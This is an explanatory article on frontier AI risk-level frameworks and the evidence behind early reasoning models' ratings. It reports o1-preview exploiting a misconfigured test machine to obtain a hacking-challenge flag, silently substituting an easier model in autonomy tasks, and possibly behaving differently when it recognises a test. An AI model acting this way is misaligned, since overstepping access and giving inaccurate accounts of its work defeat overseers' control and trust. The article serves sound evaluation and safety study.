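# Risk levels for frontier AI models, and whether reasoning models warrant higher ones

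## What a risk level is and how a model is given one (2023 to mid-2024)

A risk level is a step on a scale of danger that an AI company uses to decide how much protection a model needs. The scale in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), for instance, has four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Before releasing a model, the company tests it for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems, and then rates it on the scale. The rating determines whether the company may release the model, how closely it must guard the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy), and, at the top of the scale, whether it may continue developing the model. Companies drew up these scales as voluntary commitments. Lawmakers set separate legal thresholds, based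 mostly on the amount of computing used in training.

The ratings are for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, June 2024) gave as its examples OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI (2024) described this training in the system card for its o1 models, the report a company publishes with a model on its testing, ratings and safeguards. It reported that the models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. OpenAI expected this to bring large benefits, but also "potential risks that stem from heightened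 intelligence". A model that can check its work and start again is more useful to a chemist with a hard problem, even if the chemist intends harm. Each stronger generation of reasoning models has therefore reopened the question of whether the ratings should go up.

### Why the companies set thresholds in advance

All the schemes are based on capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do to reach a risk level. The companies deliberately wrote the higher thresholds before they had any model that met them.

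The plan came largely from METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that a developer state what level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would stop releasing models, or stop making them more capable, until the protections improve. METR wanted such a policy to specify which observations would signal danger, which protections were in place, and how the developer would catch the danger signs early. It also wanted the developer to be ready to pause and to give outsiders some way to check that it was following the policy.

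In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company doesn't simply wait to see what each model can do. He argued that the general trend of improvement is predictable because it follows the supply of computation, which he put at growing eightfold a year, but that the arrival of a specific skill, such as constructing biological weapons, is not. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of spontaneously growing a rocket booster. A carmaker would then want to inspect every model and decide beforehand what to do if it found a booster. Amodei called this an if-then structure: if a model shows certain dangerous abilities, the company will not release it or train a stronger one until certain safeguards are in place.

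A company that judges its own model after paying for a huge training run has strong reasons to decide that anything worrying it finds is tolerable. A criterion that the company fixed beforehand is harder to argue away in hindsight. Koessler and colleagues made this point about limits on risk, but it also applies to limits on ability. They added that a company that cannot shift the limit may still be tempted to skew the measurement, since it can gain from a low reading.

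OpenAI also had a more practical reason. Strengthening security against theft takes time, and starting only when a model turns out to be dangerous is too late. OpenAI therefore promised to forecast future ratings as well as assign current ones.

METR also hoped that people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought the alarm premature could both accept a rule that stops development only if tests find danger. Such a rule depends on the quality of the tests, and METR acknowledged that the science was very new and that nobody could promise measurements that would catch early warnings without constantly raising false alarms. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It also allowed an exception for a developer that thought its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. That developer could continue scaling if it told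 its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds of some kind, according to Koessler and colleagues.

### The three original schemes

Anthropic published first, releasing its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It modelled the policy's structure on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). The policy's levels are called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Strictly, an ASL is a set of safeguards rather than a grade of danger, but Anthropic used "an ASL-3 model" as shorthand for a model whose abilities call for ASL-3 safeguards.

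ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for the models of the day, including Anthropic's Claude 2, which might give out some weapons-related information but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of replicating itself without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate over a list of test tasks. A model that needed further work to reach ASL-3 still qualified if that work cost less than 1% of the original training. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it.

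Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, which matters for any later comparison between companies. If they were included, each company could point to the others' dangerous models and conclude that its own added no risk, so the standard would weaken with every release. A model could still move down a level if society's defences improved.

The biosafety analogy fails at the top of the scale, as Anthropic acknowledged. Laboratories know which pathogens belong in the highest biosafety level because the pathogens exist, whereas nobody had built an ASL-4 model. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. It also committed itself to pause training whenever a model's abilities outran the safeguards ready for them. (It rewrote the policy in February 2026.)

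OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a scheme that rates each model separately in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), persuasion and model autonomy. Each category has the same four levels. The table paraphrases the definitions for the three categories that have mattered most since. In the cybersecurity column, a zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.

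| Level | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Useful help only with non-programming work, such as translation | Single actions on explicit instruction |
| Medium | Meaningful help to existing experts in making a known threat | Makes attackers markedly more productive at key tasks (for example, more than 2x time saved) | Varied chains of actions, including acquiring resources, or well-specified coding tasks on a small codebase |
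| High | An expert can develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training can make a threat | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets alone, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | Open-ended, novel machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, anyone at all can make a known one, or the model with equipment completes the whole production cycle alone | Working zero-day exploits across all software projects, or novel attacks on hardened targets from a bare goal | Survives and replicates in the wild, escapes current security, or does AI research fully autonomously |

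The line between Medium and High in the CBRN column has caused the most argument. At Medium, a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance that increases ability for existing experts" to create a known threat. At High, it either "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector" or gives meaningfully improved assistance to "anyone with basic training in a relevant field". OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI reasoned that helping experts adds limited risk because they already have the knowledge and have reputations to consider. Helping people who have taken one university course greatly increases the number of people who could make a weapon.

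OpenAI attached no number to "meaningfully" in those sentences. It did publish a sample scorecard with sketches of the tests it had in mind. In one, undergraduates with some biology coursework would write instructions for developing a biological agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine plus GPT. The difference between the two success rates is the uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The sample gave both rates as a placeholder, "X%". OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. That was reasonable in 2023, but without a number, two careful people could look at the same uplift and disagree about the rating.

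Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the third to publish a framework, in May 2024. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets separate capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, rather than one general scale. At these thresholds, a model may pose heightened risk unless the company takes countermeasures. The first version had seven, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The two biosecurity thresholds were significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biological threats and significantly enabling an expert, at PhD level or above, to develop novel ones. In machine learning, the lower threshold was the ability to significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the higher was the ability to automate the research entirely at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

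Google's scheme was weaker than the other two on what would happen once a model reached a threshold. Google listed five levels of security and four levels of control over deployment. The stricter deployment levels would require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular use is acceptably safe. Google left matching these levels to the thresholds for later, and in the meantime it would draw up a response plan when a model set off the alarm. If suitable safeguards were not ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

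The schemes use different terms but set their middle warning level for biology at about the same point. OpenAI's "basic training" clause at High, Google's amateur threshold and the misuse half of ASL-3 all describe a model that would let people cause a known kind of catastrophe they could not have caused before. The schemes differ more in what they rate. OpenAI gives a model four ratings and takes the worst, Google checks seven separate thresholds, and Anthropic in 2023 asked whether the whole model needed the next set of safeguards. Anthropic kept that basic design in its October 2024 revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which describes the ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures for training and deploying models safely.

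### When the companies test

A threshold doesn't help if a model passes it between tests. Anthropic and Google both dealt with this by adding a safety buffer, so that a model would trigger a warning before it reached the level of ability the company feared. Both measured the buffer in effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computation a model's training would have taken without improvements in technique.

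Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed to set the alarm a factor of six below the feared threshold. A model that just missed the alarm would be at most two-thirds of the way to the threshold by the next test, and would set off the alarm then. Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase, with an alarm also meant to sound a factor of six below the threshold, so a model that just missed the alarm could reach the threshold as the next test fell due. Google DeepMind (2024), announcing the framework, nonetheless promised to test often enough to give notice before a model reached a threshold.

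This arithmetic suits models that improve by getting bigger better than it suits reasoning models, which owe much of their gain to reinforcement learning late in training. Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute with measures such as how well a model predicts text, but a model might become far better at planning an experiment with little change on that measure. The companies had a second trigger for such cases. Anthropic and Google also tested every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and OpenAI's triggers were a doubling of effective compute and any "major algorithmic breakthrough". Here too, the company decides whether a new training method counts as a breakthrough.

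### From test to rating

Rating a model starts with a threat model, which is an account of how the model's abilities could lead to harm. It describes who the attacker is, what the attacker lacks, and which of those gaps the model could fill. The next step is to set a threshold, a process Google described most plainly. Google identifies the main paths to harm and sets the threshold at the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause harm along them. For example, if would-be bioterrorists are held back by a lack of laboratory know-how, the threshold should not be based on whether a model can recite facts from virology textbooks.

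Testers then examine a version of the model that has no safeguards and that the public will never use. Anthropic gave two reasons for this. A model with safety training may refuse a dangerous request that it could fulfil, so the test would miss that ability. And a thief who stole the weights could almost certainly remove the safety training by fine-tuning, for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. The pre-mitigation rating comes from tests done before the company applies safeguards, so it describes the model a thief would have.

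A rule-out test is deliberately easier than the dangerous task it checks for, so a clear failure shows that the model cannot do the real thing. A model that fails a multiple-choice test on virology will not be able to guide a novice through making a virus, so the company can skip an expensive trial. Anthropic planned its testing in stages along these lines. Passing the easy test proves much less, because the real task may have obstacles the test left out. A company that can no longer rule out a level, but has not shown that the model reaches it, may still apply that level as a precautionary rating, as companies did over biology in 2025.

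How hard the testers try matters as much as what they test. Elicitation is their effort to bring out a model's full ability with tools, prompts, thinking time or further training. OpenAI promised to test the "worst known case", including versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse. In one of its worked scenarios, the testing team discovers a much better prompting technique, and that alone changes the forecast for cybersecurity to Critical within six months. Anthropic conceded that nobody can yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. A Low rating is always uncertain, because someone with a better method might get the model to succeed at a task it failed in testing.

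At OpenAI, the Preparedness team runs the tests and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel from across the company. The group weighs the evidence, and its chair sends a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. Leadership appoints the group's members and makes the decision, which the board of directors can reverse. OpenAI says leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The framework provides for outside audits, at intervals the group sets or when leadership or the board asks for one. Even so, the check on a rating that suits the company is mostly internal, and a board that wanted to overrule the chief executive would have to rely on evidence the company's own staff had gathered.

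If the rating is too high for release, the company adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, install filters that detect them, or limit access to users it trusts. It then tests the model again with the safeguards on to get the post-mitigation rating. These later tests check whether the safeguards work. For ASL-3, Anthropic wanted world-class experts to spend many dozens of hours on each topic trying to extract dangerous help from the protected model, and to fail.

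The public learns the outcome from the system card. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published that August, is an early complete example. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, probed successive versions of the model from March to June. OpenAI also ran its own tests in the four categories throughout training and again before launch. The Safety Advisory Group recommended borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for the other three categories. The model that is rated may differ slightly from the one customers use. For o1, OpenAI ran its Preparedness tests on a near-final version and judged that the remaining changes, which it described as better formatting and instruction-following, were too small to affect the result.

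### An invented model under OpenAI's 2023 rule

In a fictional example, biology students who have taken one course write much better plans for a dangerous biological agent when they use a model called Heron than when they use a search engine. The Safety Advisory Group therefore recommends High for CBRN, and leadership agrees. Heron's risk levels in the other categories are lower. The company then adds refusals and filters and runs the tests again.

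| Category | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | Medium |
| CBRN | High | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |
| **Overall** | **High** | **Medium** |

The overall rating is the highest of the four category ratings, so Heron is High before safeguards because of CBRN alone. The company must already have hardened its security against theft. It may not release Heron yet, because OpenAI allowed deployment only if the rating after mitigation was Medium or below. It may keep developing Heron, because the limit for further development was High after mitigation. Once CBRN falls to Medium in the second round of tests, the overall rating is Medium and the company may release the model.

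If the filters had failed and CBRN had stayed at High, excellent results in the other three categories would not have helped. The company might still have released Heron to a few vetted laboratories, because OpenAI listed restricting access to trusted parties among the measures that could lower a rating. If someone found a way of prompting Heron a year later that raised its cybersecurity rating to Critical, the company would have to stop making the model more capable until safeguards brought the rating back to High. It would also need dependable evidence that Heron would not begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

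OpenAI set a model's overall risk level at its highest category score because abilities in different fields do not improve at the same rate, and danger in one field is enough to make a model dangerous. But the overall level can hide large differences between models. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o was Medium overall only because of persuasion, where it was borderline. A model rated Medium in all four categories would also have been Medium overall, as would one that fell just short of High in biology. Anyone comparing two generations of models therefore needs the category scores as well.

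### Thresholds of ability and thresholds of risk

Engineers define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and none of these ratings measures that. A risk threshold is a limit on that combination. Other industries have had such limits for decades, and Koessler and colleagues collected examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The equivalent for AI might be a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

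OpenAI called its steps "risk levels", but its table defines them by what a model can do and gives no probability of harm. Under Koessler and colleagues' definitions, these levels are capability thresholds, like Anthropic's and Google's. The post-mitigation rating is something of a hybrid, because it depends on who can use a capability as well as whether the model has it.

The main reason for this choice is that a company can test a model, for example by seeing how well students do with its help, but can't test the outside conditions that also determine the risk. To estimate the risk from a model that helps with biological weapons, a company would need to know how many people want such a weapon, how competent they are, how many would turn to an AI model, and how well public health systems would cope with an attack. There is also no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a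 rate, as an aviation regulator can from past failures.

Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could possibly cause large-scale harm, and neglected how likely that was. The resulting limits may be needlessly strict if few attackers exist or society has good defences. They can also be too lax, because an ability that looks modest in testing may matter a great deal if thousands of people are waiting to use it. Without a common unit, "High" in persuasion and "High" in CBRN may not represent similar amounts of danger, although OpenAI attached the same restrictions to both.

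Koessler and colleagues proposed using risk estimates one stage earlier, to set the capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and use that to work out which abilities would push the risk past the limit. Those abilities would become the capability thresholds, and the company would base its day-to-day decisions on them. Koessler and colleagues did not want risk estimates to determine decisions on their own until the estimates became more reliable, and they thought regulators, not companies, had the most legitimacy to decide what risk is acceptable.

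The companies mostly kept to capabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper of March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)

 describes capability thresholds as the approach that frontier safety frameworks most commonly adopt. OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025 put a size on severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no quantitative probability for any of the specific risks it covers.

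## The first reasoning models are rated Medium (September 2024 to February 2025)

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller, faster o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The company's Safety Advisory Group rated both Medium overall. GPT-4o had received the same overall rating a month earlier, but persuasion was its only Medium category. o1-preview was rated Medium for both persuasion and CBRN, up from Low for CBRN, while cybersecurity and model autonomy stayed at Low. OpenAI released three more reasoning systems in under six months and rated the last one Medium in all four categories.

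| System | System card | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium (borderline) | Low |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

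Far more capable models have since replaced every system in the table, and OpenAI has changed its rating scale. The scores below show how the company reached its decisions at the time, but they don't indicate what current models can do.

### The evidence for Medium in biology

A Medium rating for CBRN meant that a model gave experts meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI concentrated on biology, which it considered the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry. Most of its evidence came from comparing the model's answers with experts' answers, or from letting experts use the model.

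OpenAI wrote long questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that has worked with dangerous pathogens in national-security settings. The questions covered five stages of a biological attack, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. Without safeguards, o1-preview did well on the four practical stages, often much better than GPT-4o, but badly on the idea stage. o1-preview graded the answers itself. OpenAI had first checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's judgement, but this result still carries less weight than those graded by people.

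In another test, 44 biology experts made 5,575 comparisons between models' answers and answers by human experts. They judged o1-preview's answer more accurate than the human one 72% of the time, and easier to carry out in a laboratory 74% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 52% and 54%. OpenAI drew each human answer from the three best that experts with internet access had written.

Six biologists also worked with o1-preview for a week. All six found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered, mainly because it sped up their searches. Only two said it had given them information they would not have found online. The biologists caught it inventing citations and losing track of details in very long protocols.

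This is decent evidence for a Medium rating. Nobody did any laboratory work, but the Medium threshold concerns help to experts, and experts are well placed to judge whether a plan is any good. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview could help experts with operational planning for reproducing a known biological threat. It considered the extra risk limited because they already know a great deal, but thought the ability might be an early sign of what was coming.

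### The other three categories

To test persuasion, OpenAI used posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters scored replies by people and by models. A randomly chosen reply from o1-preview beat a randomly chosen human reply about 82% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. OpenAI would have needed a rate above 95% to call the model clearly superhuman, so the persuasion rating stayed at Medium.

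The cybersecurity tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which hackers look for a piece of text hidden in deliberately vulnerable software. With 12 attempts at each challenge, the final o1-preview solved 43% of those at high-school level, none at university level and 7.3% at professional level. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk Low. In one attempt, a fault had stopped the target system from starting, so the challenge could not be solved as designed. The model scanned the network, found that a configuration error had left the controls of the test machine open, and used them to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the flag. OpenAI regarded this as ordinary troubleshooting and said its security had held, but acknowledged elements of power-seeking, because the model could not reach its goal and so gathered more resources to reach it another way. Training in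 reasoning improves planning and backtracking, which OpenAI noted had long been the bottlenecks for AI in offensive hacking.

In the autonomy tests, o1-preview failed the main tasks, such as setting up a server that runs a specified language model. It occasionally passed the automatic marking, but OpenAI's staff read those attempts and found major parts missing. In several, the model had used an easier language model than the one specified, without saying so.

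### What a Medium rating required

Moving from Low to Medium in CBRN had no binding consequence because OpenAI's release rule treated the two levels alike. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* headed its account of the ratings "Medium is the new Low", a fair description of the rules.

OpenAI strengthened its protections, though it had not promised to do so for models rated Medium. According to its system card for the full o1, by December it had filtered sensitive CBRN material out of training data, written new refusal policies, and increased its monitoring of users. It wanted these measures in place before any model reached High.

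A High rating would have stopped o1-preview's release until safeguards lowered the rating. The most important judgement in September 2024 was therefore that the model did not warrant a High rating, and the evidence for that was much weaker than the evidence for Medium.

### How a test can rule out a High rating

The line between Medium and High turned largely on help to people with only basic training. OpenAI said that o1-preview did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the work takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". That is a claim about laboratories as much as about the model. The direct way to check it is to put novices in a laboratory with and without the model and compare the results. OpenAI was developing laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released o1-preview without any results from them. Meanwhile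 it used sets of multiple-choice questions as an early indicator. (Trials with novices came later.)

Multiple-choice questions can rule out a model's ability to coach a beginner through laboratory work only if they are clearly easier than that coaching and the model clearly fails them. A model that fails a harder test may still be a good coach.

In autumn 2024, Luca Righetti applied this standard to o1-preview and found no test that met both conditions. He worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had funded two of the three tests he examined, but he wrote in a personal capacity.

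| Test | o1-preview | Experts | Easier than coaching a novice? | Clear failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | About 79%, with web search | Probably | No |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge | 69.1% | No figure published in September | Uncertain | Nobody outside could tell |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 60%, with specialist software | Probably not | Worse than experts, better than guessing (20%) |

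**ProtocolQA** has 108 questions about laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, and the model has to pick the correction. Righetti thought this was at the easy end of real laboratory skill, so a clear failure would have been good evidence against a High rating. But o1-preview did not fail. OpenAI's chart showed a near-final version at about 74%, and the text beside it gave 81% for the final one. OpenAI did not mention how people score. The test's makers had measured experts at about 79%, roughly two questions below o1-preview. Righetti also pointed out that the experts could search the web, while it wasn't clear that the model could.

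Gryphon Scientific's test covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that published papers leave out. Some answers are obscure to anyone who hasn't tried the protocol, and others require tracking down a paper's authors. Before safeguards, o1-preview scored 69.1% and GPT-4o 66.7%. OpenAI called this 2.4-point improvement non-trivial, which overstates it. Righetti's main complaint was that there was no expert score for comparison. Difficult question sets often contain mistakes, and he cited a review of the virology questions in MMLU, a widely used benchmark, which found that only 43% were free of errors. If Gryphon's set had similar faults, 69% might already be the best an expert could do. The average can also hide risk, because a model that knew one pathogen thoroughly and another hardly at all could get the same score as one that was mediocre on both, but would be much more dangerous.

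Cloning Scenarios is the only one of the three tests on which o1-preview did clearly worse than experts. Its questions describe long experiments in copying and joining DNA and ask about the outcome, such as the length of the resulting strand. Experts spend between 10 minutes and an hour on each question, use specialist software, and get only 60% right. The research organisation FutureHouse made the test to find out whether models could help professional biologists with new research, and some routes to a weapon involve no cloning. Scoring below experts on it is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't help a beginner.

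GPT-4o, both versions of o1-mini and the unprotected o1-preview all scored exactly 39.4% on Cloning Scenarios, and Righetti wondered if something had gone wrong with the measurement. The set has only 33 questions, so 39.4% is 13 right answers, and each question is worth about three percentage points. The matching scores may be a coincidence, but a test this small can't separate models that differ by a modest amount.

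Righetti also doubted that a model's solo score measures what a person could do with it. With GPT-4o's help, novices' scores on an earlier set of biology questions had risen from 20–30% to 50–70%, yet OpenAI's later chart showed GPT-4o scoring near zero on its own. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking in between. Still, a person using a model can break a problem into parts, notice a suspicious answer and ask again, and the multiple-choice tests didn't include a person working with the model.

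He concluded that he couldn't tell from the published tests whether o1-preview was High, and he doubted that OpenAI could either. He also credited the company with publishing enough detail to make the criticism possible, which its competitors mostly had not done.

Evidence in an appendix to the September card doesn't fit easily with OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI reported that external scientists judged o1-preview significantly better than existing models at proposing laboratory protocols that were "plausible, thorough, and comprehensive enough for novices". The scientists also found that it couldn't design DNA constructs without outside tools and that its chemistry advice left out explosive hazards and toxic by-products. A protocol that a novice can follow on paper is also a long way from a successful experiment, but this was the kind of help that the High threshold was about.

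### Expert scores, and tests that disagree

The card for the full o1, published in December 2024, filled several of the gaps. It reported that the median expert scored 57% on the Gryphon test and that the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. o1-preview's 69.1% fell between the two, so Righetti's suspicion about that test was at least partly right.

OpenAI also had better evidence for its position. It removed the answer choices from the 108 ProtocolQA questions, asked for short written answers, and gave this harder version to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 57%. Every model, including o1-preview and o1, scored below the median. This version is closer to what a novice would need, because someone whose experiment has just failed doesn't get a list of possible answers. Of all these results,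 it is the closest to a clear failure by the models, but it came three months after OpenAI decided to release o1-preview.

BioLP-bench, which also requires short written answers about faulty protocols, gave a different result. Its published expert score is 38.4%. In OpenAI's tests, o1-preview scored 36% and o1 scored 33–34%, so on this evidence the models were almost as good as the experts.

BioLP-bench describes such conflicts as a serious problem. On the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, an older version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% and GPT-4o scored 53%, but on BioLP-bench they scored 7.1% and 17%. If both tests measured skill at fixing protocols, the relative gap between the two models should be similar on each. One reply was that BioLP-bench is harder, since experts and o1-preview both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA. That explains o1-preview's results but not the difference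 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The expert scores aren't strictly comparable either, because BioLP-bench used graduate students and ProtocolQA used scientists with doctorates.

The conflict got worse with the next model, o3-mini. In January 2025 it reached the expert score on BioLP-bench but scored only 18% on the written version of ProtocolQA before safeguards and 23% after, about half the median expert's score or less. A company that had run only one of these tests would have worried about High or felt safe depending on which one it chose.

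OpenAI had better evidence that o1 did not meet the other criterion for High, enabling an expert to develop a *novel* threat. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national-security problems in the life sciences, tried 34 scenarios with the unprotected o1. OpenAI reported that they rated 22 Medium, 12 Low and none High. The model was good at pulling together published literature but gave them no significant help in designing something new and workable. This was a better test than a quiz because people with the relevant expertise were doing something close to the feared task.

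For novices, the published evidence neither showed that these models were High nor ruled it out. OpenAI's argument that the need for hands-on skill was the obstacle was plausible, and the written ProtocolQA results support it, but it remained unproven. In the January card, OpenAI wrote that models could not "yet" replace laboratory skills, a word it had not used in September or December.

### o3-mini and deep research

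The full o1 received the same risk ratings as o1-preview but did worse on several tests. It solved 13% of the professional hacking challenges, while o1-preview, retested by the same method, solved 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

On 31 January 2025, OpenAI rated a model Medium for autonomy for the first time, in its system card for o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025). The deciding result came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, of which OpenAI used 477. The model has to fix a fault without seeing the tests that will check its work. o3-mini solved 61% using internal tools for editing files and finding errors. OpenAI judged that it now met one of the 2023 descriptions of Medium, the ability to do well-specified coding tasks.

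o3-mini did not come close to High, which required open-ended machine-learning research. It scored 0% when OpenAI asked it to reproduce real code changes made by the company's engineers. OpenAI suspected that the cause was poor instruction-following, because the model kept calling a tool that did not exist, so the score is a doubtful measure of its research ability. Better evidence came from a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, in which o3-mini won medals less often than o1-preview had.

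The 61% is also hard to compare with other models' scores, because OpenAI gave o3-mini better tools. With Agentless, the simpler set-up that OpenAI used for all the other models, o3-mini solved 39%, while the full o1, which OpenAI had rated Low for autonomy eight weeks before, solved 48%. OpenAI reported no run of o1 with the better tools. Part of the rise from Low to Medium may therefore have come from the tools, and o1 would quite possibly have been rated Medium too if OpenAI had tested it the same way.

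On 25 February, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated the company's deep research product Medium in all four categories, the first Medium rating for cybersecurity. The product uses an early version of the o3 reasoning model to search the web in many steps, read what it finds and write a report. OpenAI tested versions with and without safety training, and tried them with and without web browsing to see which setup brought out more ability.

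Outsiders can't easily tell how OpenAI turned a hacking score into a risk level. The month before, o3-mini had solved 61% of the high-school challenges and 21% at each of the two harder levels, and OpenAI had left it at Low. The Medium threshold concerned attackers' productivity, which can't be read directly from a contest score. OpenAI's "indicators" linked results to possible risk levels, but the Safety Advisory Group made the final judgement.

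Deep research had the same overall rating as GPT-4o, although three categories had risen from Low to Medium between August 2024 and February 2025.

### Thinking time, attempts and tools

A rating treats ability as a property of the model, but much of a reasoning model's ability depends on how people run it. The model may succeed at a task it would fail with a single quick answer if it can think for longer, try again or use better tools. This is true of older models too, but reasoning models are built to turn extra computing at the time of use into better answers, so the choice of test conditions matters more.

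A model is more likely to solve a problem if it gets several attempts. Suppose it solves a hacking challenge in one attempt out of 20. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one attempt and about 46% for 12. Real attempts at the same problem aren't fully independent, so the true gain is usually smaller. Whether a tester should count one attempt or 12 depends on how easily the attacker can detect a failure and try again. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked and can easily try again, while somebody following a bad laboratory protocol may lose weeks before finding out. OpenAI gave its models 12 attempts at each hacking challenge. For the biology quizzes in the September card, it had the model answer every question 32 times and took the most common answer, since a user without the answer key can't pick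 out the right one.

The software around a model also makes a large difference to its performance. METR, which had access to o1-preview for six days, tested it as an agent, working through tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. In a basic set-up, o1-preview did worse than models already on the market. OpenAI reported that it matched the best of them after METR adapted the set-up, partly by having the model choose among several options at each step. METR thought that only a small share of the remaining failures came from real limits in the model, and that extra computing or a little fine-tuning would improve its performance further. In December, METR got results from the full o1 similar to those of people given two hours per task. It estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, such as mistakes in using the tools.

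Sometimes the same model later received a different score. In September, OpenAI reported that the final o1-preview solved 0% of the university-level hacking challenges. In December, it reported 25% for the same model and explained that it had updated its evaluation method. The earlier 0% therefore did not prove that the model was unable to solve such challenges. The model's cybersecurity rating was Low both times.

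Scores can also rise after release, when outsiders find better methods. Righetti's example was a Google security team that combined GPT-4 Turbo with specialised debugging tools several months after the model's launch. The team raised its results on a hacking benchmark from between 5% and 25% to between 75% and 100%, depending on the task. But when the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software, it saw no clear effect on Cloning Scenarios, although the tools helped with another biology task. Developers can address this by forecasting the improvement. Anthropic had estimated a 30% chance that its Claude 3 model would set off at least one of its harder CBRN tests within three months. OpenAI had promised forecasts in its 2023 framework, but the o1-preview card included none.

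OpenAI was open about much of this. From December it described its results as a lower bound on what its models could do, and mentioned further fine-tuning, longer runs and different software as ways to get more out of them. But this fits badly with how the company used the tests. A lower bound can show that a model has reached a level, but showing that it hasn't takes an upper bound, or at least a test so much easier than the real task that no likely improvement would close the gap. OpenAI's biology tests in September 2024 neither set an upper bound nor were that much easier than the real task.

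A reasoning model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that became more serious with later models.

### Safety training through reasoning

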